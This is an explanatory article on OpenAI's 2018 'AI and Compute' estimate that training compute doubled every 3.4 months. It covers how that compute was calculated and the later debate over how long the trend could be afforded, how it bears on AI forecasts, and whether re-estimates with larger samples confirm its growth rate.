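# OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend: the debate over whether it could last, and what happened

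## What did "AI and Compute" measure, and what did it predict?

Training a neural network means repeatedly running examples through it, comparing its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusting its internal numbers. This takes a very large number of additions and multiplications, and AI researchers call that computing work "compute". On May 16, 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which estimated how much compute the largest training runs had used since 2012.

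Their post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), put the doubling time at 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. Over the whole period, compute grew more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the long-run trend in the number of transistors on a chip, has a doubling time of about two years, which would have given a sevenfold increase. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a wider count and found slower growth, of four to five times a year for notable AI models since 2010. Part of the dispute over the 3.4-month trend is about what Amodei and Hernandez counted, and for which systems.

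### The quantity and its unit

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication. Training runs use so many of them that OpenAI counted in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at 10^15 operations per second. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounded to 10^20.

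Training compute here means the number of operations used to train a single model, excluding earlier trial runs and all later use of the finished model. Amodei and Hernandez preferred it to chip speed or data center size because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. They also chose it because, of the three drivers of AI progress they named (better algorithms, more data and more compute), only compute was easy to measure.

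"AI and Compute" estimated the number of operations a machine actually performed, which is well below what its chips could do at peak speed. It counted an addition and a multiplication as separate operations, whatever the numerical precision, and ignored ensembles, which are groups of models whose answers are combined.

### Two estimates for AlexNet

The series starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its makers trained it on two graphics cards (GPUs) sold for video games. In an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez described the machine as roughly "somebody's souped-up gaming rig".

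OpenAI had two ways of estimating a run. The first is to count the operations in the network's design:

1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP = 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

The factor of 2 is there because each add-multiply is two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, in which the network computes its answer, and the more expensive backward pass, in which the computer works out how to correct it. (The rounded inputs give slightly more than 4.7; the post has the lower figure.)

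The second way needs only the hardware and the time. AlexNet's makers reported five to six days of training on two cards:

2 cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s per card × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The last factor is utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for GPUs, from their own experience. They counted operations directly for most of the systems and fell back on GPU time for "a significant minority". Where the papers allowed it they did both, and in most cases they also checked with the researchers who had built the system. The post has five such double estimates, in petaflop/s-days:

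| System | Task | Counting operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automated network design | 22 | 31 |

The widest gap is a factor of 1.4, well within the accuracy of "a factor 2-3" that OpenAI aimed for. Some other entries are less certain. For Google's Neural Machine Translation, the reported hardware and time give about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but made one pass over it instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, to get 79. The entry for Neural Architecture Search covers the training of 12,800 separate networks, so it only loosely counts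 as a single model. The appendix has no worked calculation for AlphaGo Zero, the system at the top of the chart.

### Fifteen systems and a line

The chart shows 15 hand-picked systems. Each was relatively well known, used a lot of compute for its time, and had enough published detail for that compute to be estimated. The chart therefore leaves out smaller or less prominent training runs, as well as any by laboratories that kept their methods secret.

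"AI and Compute" did not apply the second rule strictly. It included DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, two hundred times less than AlexNet, although it came later. OpenAI also listed, outside the analysis, important results that had needed little compute. One was "Attention is all you need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design that later language models are based on. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days.

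The headline figure of "more than 300,000x" is the ratio of the training compute of the largest system, AlphaGo Zero, to that of the first, AlexNet. DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, in October 2017. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing that by AlexNet's 0.0054 gives about 344,000, and using 0.0058 instead gives about 321,000. A factor of 300,000 is a little over 18 doublings (2^18 is 262,144). At 3.4 months each, 18 doublings take 61 months, or just over five years, which is about the time between the two systems.

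Errors in the individual estimates have little effect on a growth rate calculated this way. If the AlphaGo Zero figure were three times too high, correcting it would remove about 1.6 of the 18 doublings and lengthen the doubling time between the two end points from roughly 3.3 months to 3.6. The choice of systems on the chart affects the rate much more, and the results of later re-estimates with larger samples depended on that choice.

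Early replies to the post cite a doubling time of 3.5 months because the post originally did. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after, preserves the original wording, including the comparison with Moore's law, whose 18-month doubling time would have given a 12-fold increase. It also copied the original chart's caption, which gives 3.43 months for the line of best fit. OpenAI later changed the doubling time in the text to 3.4 months and that of Moore's law to two years. The first change alters total growth over five years by a factor of only about 1.4. The second makes the contrast with Moore's law look somewhat larger, because Moore's law would then have given a 7-fold increase instead of a 12-fold one.

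### Where the growth came from

Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of the growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and less of it to better chips. This matters for forecasts because growth from buying more chips has a different limit from growth from better chips.

OpenAI divided the history into stages. Before 2012, few people used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results on the chart used one to eight GPUs, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, but splitting the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers overcame this limit, at least for some applications, with much larger batches of examples, automated searches that train many networks in parallel,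 and self-play methods like AlphaGo Zero's. Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, and faster connections between chips also helped.

In November 2019 OpenAI published an addendum that extended the series back to the perceptron of 1959, an early learning machine. Up to 2012, compute doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. Hao (2019) reported the result for *MIT Technology Review* in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*. The "seven times" in her title is the ratio of the doubling times, 24 months to 3.4. These correspond to growth of about 1.4 times a year before 2012 and 11.5 times a year after.

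The older figures are rougher, and OpenAI aimed only to get them right to within a factor of ten. The chart names no system between the perceptron and NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to pronounce English text, so the early end of the trend line depends on the perceptron alone. The break in the trend around 2012 does not depend on it. The addendum suggested that the pattern came from limits on how much compute a researcher could use and from the willingness to spend on larger experiments. It also noted that the "AI winters", the periods when funding dried up, had little visible effect on the compute used by learning systems. The data do not include expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules and drew much of the investment in those decades.

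### The forecast

Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They thought the trend could go on for "several more years" if there was enough economic incentive, but they gave no end date or probability.

"AI and Compute" gave partly technical reasons why the trend might continue. Many startups were designing AI chips, and some claimed large gains in operations per watt within one or two years. Rearranging existing hardware might also lower the cost of each operation. Newer methods of spreading work over many chips could in principle be combined to multiply their gains. For example, a search over many network designs could train each candidate on many chips.

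OpenAI also argued that there was room to spend more on training. It believed that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. The amortized cost, the share of that price charged to one training run, was much lower. Companies used most of their neural-network compute for inference, which means running finished models for users, so they already owned or could afford far more chips than anyone had yet trained on. Hernandez later told Koehler and colleagues that Google had once calculated it would have to double its data centers just to run the speech model if perhaps a fifth of searches came in by voice. OpenAI also pointed out that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away".

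"AI and Compute" concedes that the trend must end, because cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run and physics would limit how efficient each chip could become. A machine that cost a few million dollars would have to become between 100,000 and a million times more expensive to take the world's entire hardware budget of about a trillion dollars. If its price rose tenfold a year along with the compute, that would happen in five or six years. Cheaper chips would delay this, and Carey calculated by how much in July 2018.

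Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a firmer prediction than the post did. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, quoted by Carey, he said, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years," and added that this assumed only proven hardware. The post made a weaker claim, which is much harder to refute than his five-year prediction, because it was meant to get policymakers and researchers to start work on safety and malicious use at once, and a reasonable chance of rapid progress was enough to justify that.

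### First reactions

Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, published the day after the post, includes four comments by researchers and journalists. The best known is from Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, who called the post "totally backwards". He argued that techies love bigger toys and will use whatever they can get, and that the chart showed only the growing resources of deep-learning researchers. Synced printed the comments without the messages they may have answered, so it is unclear exactly what Howard thought was backwards. He was probably objecting to the inference from more compute to more progress, and he did not dispute the growth rate.

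The post gives little support for that step. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that in many current domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but they offered no performance data. Will Knight of *MIT Technology Review* said in Synced that he was not sure capabilities would always advance in step with computing power. The notes to Software Engineering Daily's *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Amodei, include a similar caution that a 300,000-fold increase in compute does not make models 300,000 times better, and that some of the increase could reflect less efficient training.

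Synced's summary attributed the growth largely to better hardware, although the post described hardware as the less important cause. Quartz reporter Dave Gershgorn was most struck by how far DQN was from the other points.

Stephen Merity, formerly a senior research scientist at Salesforce, came closest to making the argument about existing fleets of chips. He wrote that the amount of compute available was "astronomical" if some technique could use vast compute effectively for a real task. His examples were architecture search and self-play, the methods used in Neural Architecture Search and AlphaGo Zero. Neither system was a commercial product. Google's Neural Machine Translation was, but its place on the chart depended on the 32-fold extrapolation.

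## How long could anyone afford the trend, and what would its end mean?

Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how long anyone could afford the trend less than two months after OpenAI's post. Carey based the estimate on how fast the cost of the largest experiment was growing, what such an experiment cost at the time, and the most that anyone would pay for one.

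He used the 3.5-month doubling time that the post then gave, which makes compute grow tenfold every 0.97 years. Falling prices offset some of the cost of this growth. The price of a computation fell tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the more recent one. Either way, prices fell far more slowly than compute grew, so most of the growth had to come from higher spending.

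Carey started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, which he estimated in two rough ways. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had put the cost of the hardware at up to $35 million, but other projects used it too. Renting the same chips from Google's cloud would also have cost about $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of that. This gave about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million with the trial runs included, though OpenAI's own guess was lower.

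He set two ceilings on what anyone would pay. Amazon and Google each spent roughly $20 billion a year on research and development, so he set the limit for a company at $20 billion. He set the limit for the US government at 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, which was about the share that the Manhattan Project had cost. The Apollo program had taken about half that share at its peak.

### A slip in the arithmetic

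Carey concluded that companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. If new hardware made computation 1,000 times cheaper, beyond the usual fall in prices, the trend would last another 3 to 4 years. He therefore estimated an overall range of 3.5 to 10 years.

A footnote in his post contains a mistake. To find how fast cost grows, one subtracts the rate at which prices fall from the rate at which compute grows, with both in tenfolds per year. Compute grew by 1/0.97, or 1.03 tenfolds a year. Prices fell by 1/12 or 1/4 of a tenfold a year. The difference is 0.95 or 0.78 tenfolds a year, so cost grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey subtracted from 0.97 instead of 1.03, treating the number of years per tenfold as the number of tenfolds per year. The two are nearly equal here, so the error is small:

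| Years until | Carey's calculation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cost grows tenfold | 1.13–1.39 | 1.05–1.28 |
| One experiment costs $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| One experiment costs $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| The same, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

The lower figure in each range assumes that prices fall slowly. Carey's conclusion holds because no plausible change to his inputs would move the dates much. If AlphaGo Zero had cost $1 million instead of $10 million, the trend would have lasted 1.05 to 1.28 years longer. Raising either ceiling tenfold would have the same effect.

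Carey stressed that these were upper bounds. The trend could stop much sooner, suddenly or gradually, if AI research turned out to be less profitable than expected. A company would have to spend a whole year's research budget on one experiment to reach the $20 billion ceiling. Keeping the trend going for much more than a decade would require the economy to grow about tenfold a year, which Carey thought could happen only if AI caused the growth.

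Research budgets were less fixed than assumed in the calculation. According to Quartz (2026), Brockman testified at a trial that OpenAI spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017 and projected $50 billion for 2026, though these are company totals, not the price of a single run.

### Brockman's five years

Carey called Brockman's five-year forecast to Congress "bold". He estimated that companies would be unable to keep up with the trend for the full five years, and that the government would have at most one year left at the end of them. On the corrected figures, the government might also have been unable to keep up by then.

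Brockman's forecast was stronger in his spoken remarks at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing on June 26, 2018 than in his written statement. According to the House transcript, he compared the growth so far to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasted 800 years, and added that after five more years it would last 100 million. This implies a further increase of about 100,000-fold, so he meant that the trend would continue at full speed. The written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), says that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but for the five-year period it forecasts only "substantial increases in compute each year", which could mean growth at almost any rate.

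With Carey's inputs, the spoken version would have led to an experiment costing between about $80 billion and $550 billion. That assumes five years of growth from a $10 million experiment, with prices falling at his two rates. To bring the cost under the $20 billion ceiling, hardware would have had to become 4 to 28 times cheaper than the price trends implied. Brockman did expect better hardware. He wrote that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 startups building AI computers, most of them with proven technology. A gain of that size was conceivable, but Brockman did not tell the committee that the forecast depended on it.

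Brockman used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come sooner than people commonly expected. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A congressman asked why his view differed from that of the Government Accountability Office, which thought AGI was decades away if it came at all. Brockman answered that rapid hardware growth left everyone "in a fog" for the next five years. He said nobody could rule out AGI within that time, though he did not predict it.

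### The CSET projection

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a report with the same title as OpenAI's, *AI and Compute: How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* They calculated the trend's cost from Google's cloud prices for its TPU chips, which came to about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran at their advertised maximum speed.

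At first they assumed that this price would stay constant. By the end of 2021 the trend line called for a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost more than $450 million to train. At a doubling every 3.4 months, the cost then passes a series of large public projects:

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend line matches |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
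| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP (about $450 billion) |
| June 2026 | The entire GDP of the United States |

Lohn and Musser thought a single model was unlikely to cost even as much as the search for the Higgs boson. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

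The projection depends very little on its assumption that the price of compute stays constant. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every four years, the projected cost passes US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubles every two years, the date is May 2027. The assumption was also close to recent experience. Amazon's cloud prices for GPUs had not changed since at least 2017, and Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Chipmakers had gained more by letting chips calculate with fewer digits, which made training two to three times faster, but Lohn and Musser expected the gains from that method to run out soon.

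At a constant price, Lohn and Musser's line reaches $20 billion around July 2023 and $200 billion around June 2024. Carey's calculation, counted from July 2018, reaches $20 billion between early 2022 and early 2023, and $200 billion between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Lohn and Musser's dates fall at or beyond the late end of his ranges, although assuming constant prices should make them earlier. This is partly because Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, the highest point on OpenAI's chart, while Lohn and Musser used a fitted line. Extended back to October 2017, their line gives about 35 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used. Carey also used a higher price. His $10 million figure, which includes trial runs, works out at about $5,400 per petaflop/s-day, 12 times Lohn and Musser's price. They deliberately kept their costs low to avoid exaggerating the problem.

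The second of their three limits, after money, was the supply of chips. From Nvidia's sales, they estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centers each year, and they assumed that each chip would last three years. On those figures, by December 2025 a model on the trend line would need every such chip in the world for three years without a break. The 35 million figure is very rough, partly because it assumes that data centers' share of Nvidia's revenue was also their share of its chips, although data center chips cost more than most. But even if the figure is ten times too high or too low, the date moves by less than a year.

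The third limit was engineering, because the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing, a language model with 530 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), needed 280 GPUs to hold a single copy. Its makers split the layers across 35 servers and each layer across eight GPUs. Chips that share a model this way must constantly exchange results, and at a large enough scale they spend much of their time waiting. Lohn and Musser called this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models. They gave no date for when it would become a limit, and it is the least quantified of the three.

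They also saw signs that the slowdown had begun. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on the trend line. Nvidia's plan for a trillion-parameter model would have been a year behind the trend if anyone had carried it out by October 2021. These signs are hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they describe the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. A later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, also described compute for the largest models as growing more slowly in the 2020s.

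### Would the trend reach the brain first?

An end to the trend would matter less if compute had already passed some decisive level. Carey's main candidate for that level was the compute needed to simulate a human brain through 18 years of childhood. An AI with that much compute, and with data, built-in knowledge and learning algorithms as good as a person's, should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can.

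The median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected was 10^18 operations per second for a simulated brain, or 1,000 petaflop/s. At that rate, the milestone of simulating an 18-year childhood, or 6,570 days, takes about 6.57 million petaflop/s-days. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860, the trend would reach that in just under three and a half years. Carey's arithmetic slip matters more here than anywhere else in his post. He projected 13 million petaflop/s-days for the year in which companies run out of money, nearly twice the milestone. With the slip corrected and prices falling slowly, the projection is about 7.3 million, a tenth above the milestone.

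That precision means little because estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely. The lowest, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, implies 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded. The highest, for a simulation of the brain's chemistry, implies 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, which the trend could not reach before the money ran out.

Carey also considered two harder milestones. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the best humans, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour a game. If AI systems generally learn this slowly, they would need the compute of a 300-year childhood, which the trend would reach 14 months later. On the corrected figures, no company could afford that much compute, and the government could only if prices fell quickly. The other milestone, simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems, would take at least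 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days and was decades away on any assumption. Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than re-running evolution, because human designers would supply the algorithm, but he did not say whether it would come before or after the 300-year milestone.

### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Carey's colleague Ben Garfinkel thought that most people had drawn the wrong lesson from OpenAI's data. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018), he pointed out that the data could be bad news for AI progress. People already knew what AI systems could do, and they had now learned that those results took far more compute than they had supposed, so each unit of compute must have achieved less. If compute had grown that fast, its growth was also less sustainable than they had thought.

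Someone who believed that compute for AI had followed Moore's law would have credited the progress since 2012 to a 12-fold increase, or about one factor of ten. The true increase was 300,000-fold, or about five and a half factors of ten, so each factor of ten had produced about a fifth as much progress as that person thought. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as prices fall, which on Carey's figures means a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years instead of every year. If compute is one of the main drivers of progress, as OpenAI held, progress should then slow down, and from a lower point than people expected.

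Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation because it is the usual one in other fields. Drug companies spend exponentially more on research while producing new drugs at about the same rate, and nobody takes the rising spending as a sign of imminent breakthroughs. He wanted anyone who treated AI differently to give a clear reason.

He knew of one candidate, the brain threshold, and thought it weak. The case for it needs a sound estimate of the compute required, a sound forecast that this compute will arrive before the money runs out, and a sound argument that compute would be nearly enough by itself. He doubted that anyone could make all three convincing. Even then, OpenAI's data would only be a reason to expect the threshold sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten, and would not make it much more likely that such a threshold exists. He added that the data cover only the richest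 projects, so they are of little use for predicting progress if it depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

### How well can anyone see capability?

*On AI and Compute*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2019, turned the disagreement into a formula:

Capability = Compute × Algorithms

OpenAI had shown that AI systems used more compute than people thought, so people had to revise their view of either the algorithms or the systems' capability. Garfinkel kept his estimate of capability fixed, since people could see what the systems did, and lowered his opinion of the algorithms. An optimist could instead keep the same opinion of the algorithms and conclude that the systems are more capable than they look. Garfinkel is right if people can measure capability well, because that leaves no room to revise it. If their impressions are vague, higher capability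 could account for some of the unexpected compute.

The writer granted that Garfinkel's choice was probably the right default, but denied that it pushed back the date of human-level AI. Worse algorithms would matter less if compute was about to overtake the brain anyway. Estimates based on the brain's useful computation, rather than on physically simulating it, are nearer 10^16 operations per second than 10^18. At that rate, the brain performs roughly 10^25 FLOP over an 18-year childhood. The post forecast that a project would use that much compute within five years, even if the trend slowed.

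A commenter then asked what would follow if people did have a good measure of capability and knew which score meant human level. The writer conceded that Garfinkel would be right in that case, provided they had also known the current score and how fast it was rising. The commenter, who claimed to judge AI by results and not by compute, concluded that forecasters who extrapolate from visible progress should predict later dates if they had not known how fast compute was growing. People who forecast from the brain's compute have no such reason to change their dates. The argument about OpenAI's data was largely about how to forecast AI, which the data could not settle.

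### Hernandez's answer

Danny Hernandez, the co-author of OpenAI's post, had discussed these questions with both critics. Carey thanks him for conversations, and Garfinkel thanks him for comments on a draft. When Arden Koehler asked him in May 2020 how the result should change expectations, he said that for him it was "a modest update towards more progress", and that this was not obvious. He agreed that if compute had been driving much of the progress, an end to the trend would slow progress down. He thought the answer depended a good deal on a person's prior beliefs.

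Hernandez based his own leaning on the possibility of thresholds. He said the human brain looks mostly like a chimpanzee's with about four times the compute, which was apparently enough to produce a very different kind of intelligence, though he acknowledged that others dispute this. If AI has similar thresholds, nobody knows where they are, and another tenfold increase in compute could cross one. This is close to the argument that Garfinkel found unconvincing, except that Hernandez did not claim to know the level, and it is a better reason for uncertainty than for optimism.

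Hernandez had also begun to measure progress in algorithms. By 2018, training a network to AlexNet's level took 25 times less compute than in 2012. He multiplied this gain by the 300,000-fold growth in compute to estimate that "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. He considered the 25-fold gain a minimum, partly because it didn't count entirely new abilities and because translation systems had become 60 times more efficient in three years.

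In their CSET report, Lohn and Musser drew the opposite conclusion from the same 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms supplied only about a fifth of the growth in effective compute, so they would have to improve much faster to make up for a stall in spending. Lohn and Musser therefore expected AI progress to continue but to depend more on clever methods and specialized applications. They advised the US government to focus on training and attracting researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

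That advice assumes that spending would level off, which Hernandez had given a reason to doubt. A company with a bill like Google's for running voice search can justify spending a very large sum to train a better model. On this argument, the ceiling on training spending depends on how much people use the product rather than on a research budget, and it could be many times higher than $20 billion. But with compute doubling every 3.4 months, each tenfold increase in the ceiling would extend the trend by only about a year.

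## Was 3.4 months the right growth rate?

Carey and Garfinkel accepted OpenAI's growth rate and argued about what it meant, while Alex Lyzhov tested it on newer systems. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (April 2021), he added seven later models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. By his count, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021.

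Staying on the trend line in 2021 would have required an experiment about 100 times larger than GPT-3. Lyzhov estimated that such an experiment would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. On the lower trend line that Lohn and Musser used in January 2022, the gap is about 50-fold.

Some of Lyzhov's estimates were rough, as the comments under his post show. One reader pointed to an older estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which would have kept the trend roughly on course. That estimate was based on 14 days of training for each of 600 agents, but Lyzhov thought the 14 days covered all the agents together. Using figures from DeepMind's later article in *Nature*, he got 2 × 10^23. Another reader then found that he had confused two units of hardware, and correcting this lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks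 the growth of AI, now lists 1.1 × 10^23, which, like both of those figures, is too low to keep the trend on course.

### GPT-3 against AlphaGo Zero

Lyzhov's case depends mostly on comparing GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, with AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. By his figures, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute.

The GPT-3 figure is solid. OpenAI reported the model's size and the amount of text in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and the factors of 2 and 3 are the same as in the AlexNet calculation:

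175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens × 2 × 3 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

(A token is a word or part of one.) *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists almost the same number, 3.14 × 10^23.

AlphaGo Zero is harder to estimate because DeepMind did not report how many machines played the practice games. In *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, the writer had to infer the number from the average length of a game of Go, and arrived at 1,595 machines with 6,380 TPUs for the smaller of DeepMind's two experiments. The larger one ran for about 40 days. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's compute therefore differ, and the ratio differs with them:

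| Estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute | FLOP | GPT-3 used |
|---|---|---|
| Lyzhov | 2 × 10^23 | About 1.5 times as much |
| OpenAI's chart (1,860 petaflop/s-days) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2.0 times as much |
| OpenAI's 300,000 × AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days | 1.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times as much |
| Epoch AI's current table | 6.5 × 10^20 | About 480 times as much |

Part of the gap between Lyzhov and OpenAI may come from rounding a petaflop/s-day up to 10^20 FLOP, which turns 1.6 × 10^23 into 1.86 × 10^23. This doesn't affect his argument, because the two systems are 31 months apart, and compute would have grown almost 600-fold in that time on the 3.4-month trend.

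Epoch AI's current figure would make a difference, because it puts GPT-3 nearly on the trend line, but it is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* had described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a slightly earlier version of the program, as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI's table doesn't explain the drop. The new figure may leave out the practice games, which *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update from Epoch AI, says used most of the two systems' compute.

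Even if the low figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, growth slowed. Google's Neural Machine Translation of 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, would then still have been the largest system when AlphaGo Zero appeared. Compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to Google's system, then every 8 months from there to GPT-3.

### A sample of 123 models

Lyzhov had about two dozen data points, most of them OpenAI's. For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. Every system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable for at least one reason, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or an important practical use. The researchers relied on their own judgment for models from 2020 onward, which had had little time to gather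 citations.

These rules differ from OpenAI's in a way that affects the result. OpenAI's chart was meant to show the models trained with the most compute. A milestone model can use little training compute, so the larger dataset mostly describes important models in general.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated compute using OpenAI's two methods. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of their paper, says they often assumed 10% utilization, while OpenAI usually assumed 33%. Using a lower figure throughout would lower the whole trend line without changing the growth rate.

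They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. If the line rises by *s* orders of magnitude a year, the doubling time in months is

12 × log10(2) / *s* ≈ 3.6 / *s*

so a slope of 0.6 means that compute doubles about every six months. To find out how uncertain each slope was, they used a bootstrap: they drew 1,000 random resamples of the models, multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors, and fitted the line again each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. They also dropped a handful of models with unusually little compute, many of them from new areas such as poker.

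| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The large-scale models are those that used far more compute than other models of the same time, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. The rest are regular-scale models.

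Epoch AI concluded that many analyses built on OpenAI's figure had overestimated the speed of development by about a factor of two. The error could be larger for the cost argument, because Carey's dates depend heavily on the growth rate. With the arithmetic corrected, a company would reach the $20 billion ceiling in about four years if compute doubled every 3.5 months, in six to nine years if it doubled every 5.7 months, and in 12 to 29 years if it doubled every 9.9 months.

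### OpenAI's five years, measured again

Sevilla and colleagues roughly reproduced OpenAI's result with their own dataset. In an appendix, they limited it to the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in December 2017. Across the remaining 31 models, about twice as many as OpenAI had used, the doubling time was 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4.

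The interval for the doubling time is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which also includes 5.7 months. The systems available in 2018 were not enough to distinguish a 3.4-month doubling time from a 5.7-month one.

The appendix has doubling times in months for three periods, with the 95% intervals in brackets:

| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
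| All | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) |
| Large-scale (from September 2015) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

Sevilla and colleagues think that either their longer period or their separation of the large-scale models is enough to explain why they got a doubling time of 5.7 months and OpenAI got 3.4. The table supports the first explanation, since training compute for all models together doubles every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022 without any separation. Separating the models has a much smaller effect. Within OpenAI's period, removing the large-scale models lengthens the doubling time only from 3.7 months to 4.5, and the interval still includes 3.4.

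In the top row, growth over the whole period is slower than in either part because the two partial lines do not meet. The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line for the following years starts at 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower. Most of the difference between 3.7 and 5.7 months comes from this drop, and little from slower growth afterward. The AlphaGo systems raised the end of the earlier line, but they can't fully explain the drop, because the regular-scale lines also fall fivefold at the same point. The mix of models in the sample probably changed too.

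### One trend or two?

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings of these numbers. Training compute may have followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months after that. Or companies may have begun training a separate class of models with far more compute in late 2015, while the compute used for ordinary models kept growing as before. In that case OpenAI drew one line through two groups, and the high-compute group at the end made it too steep.

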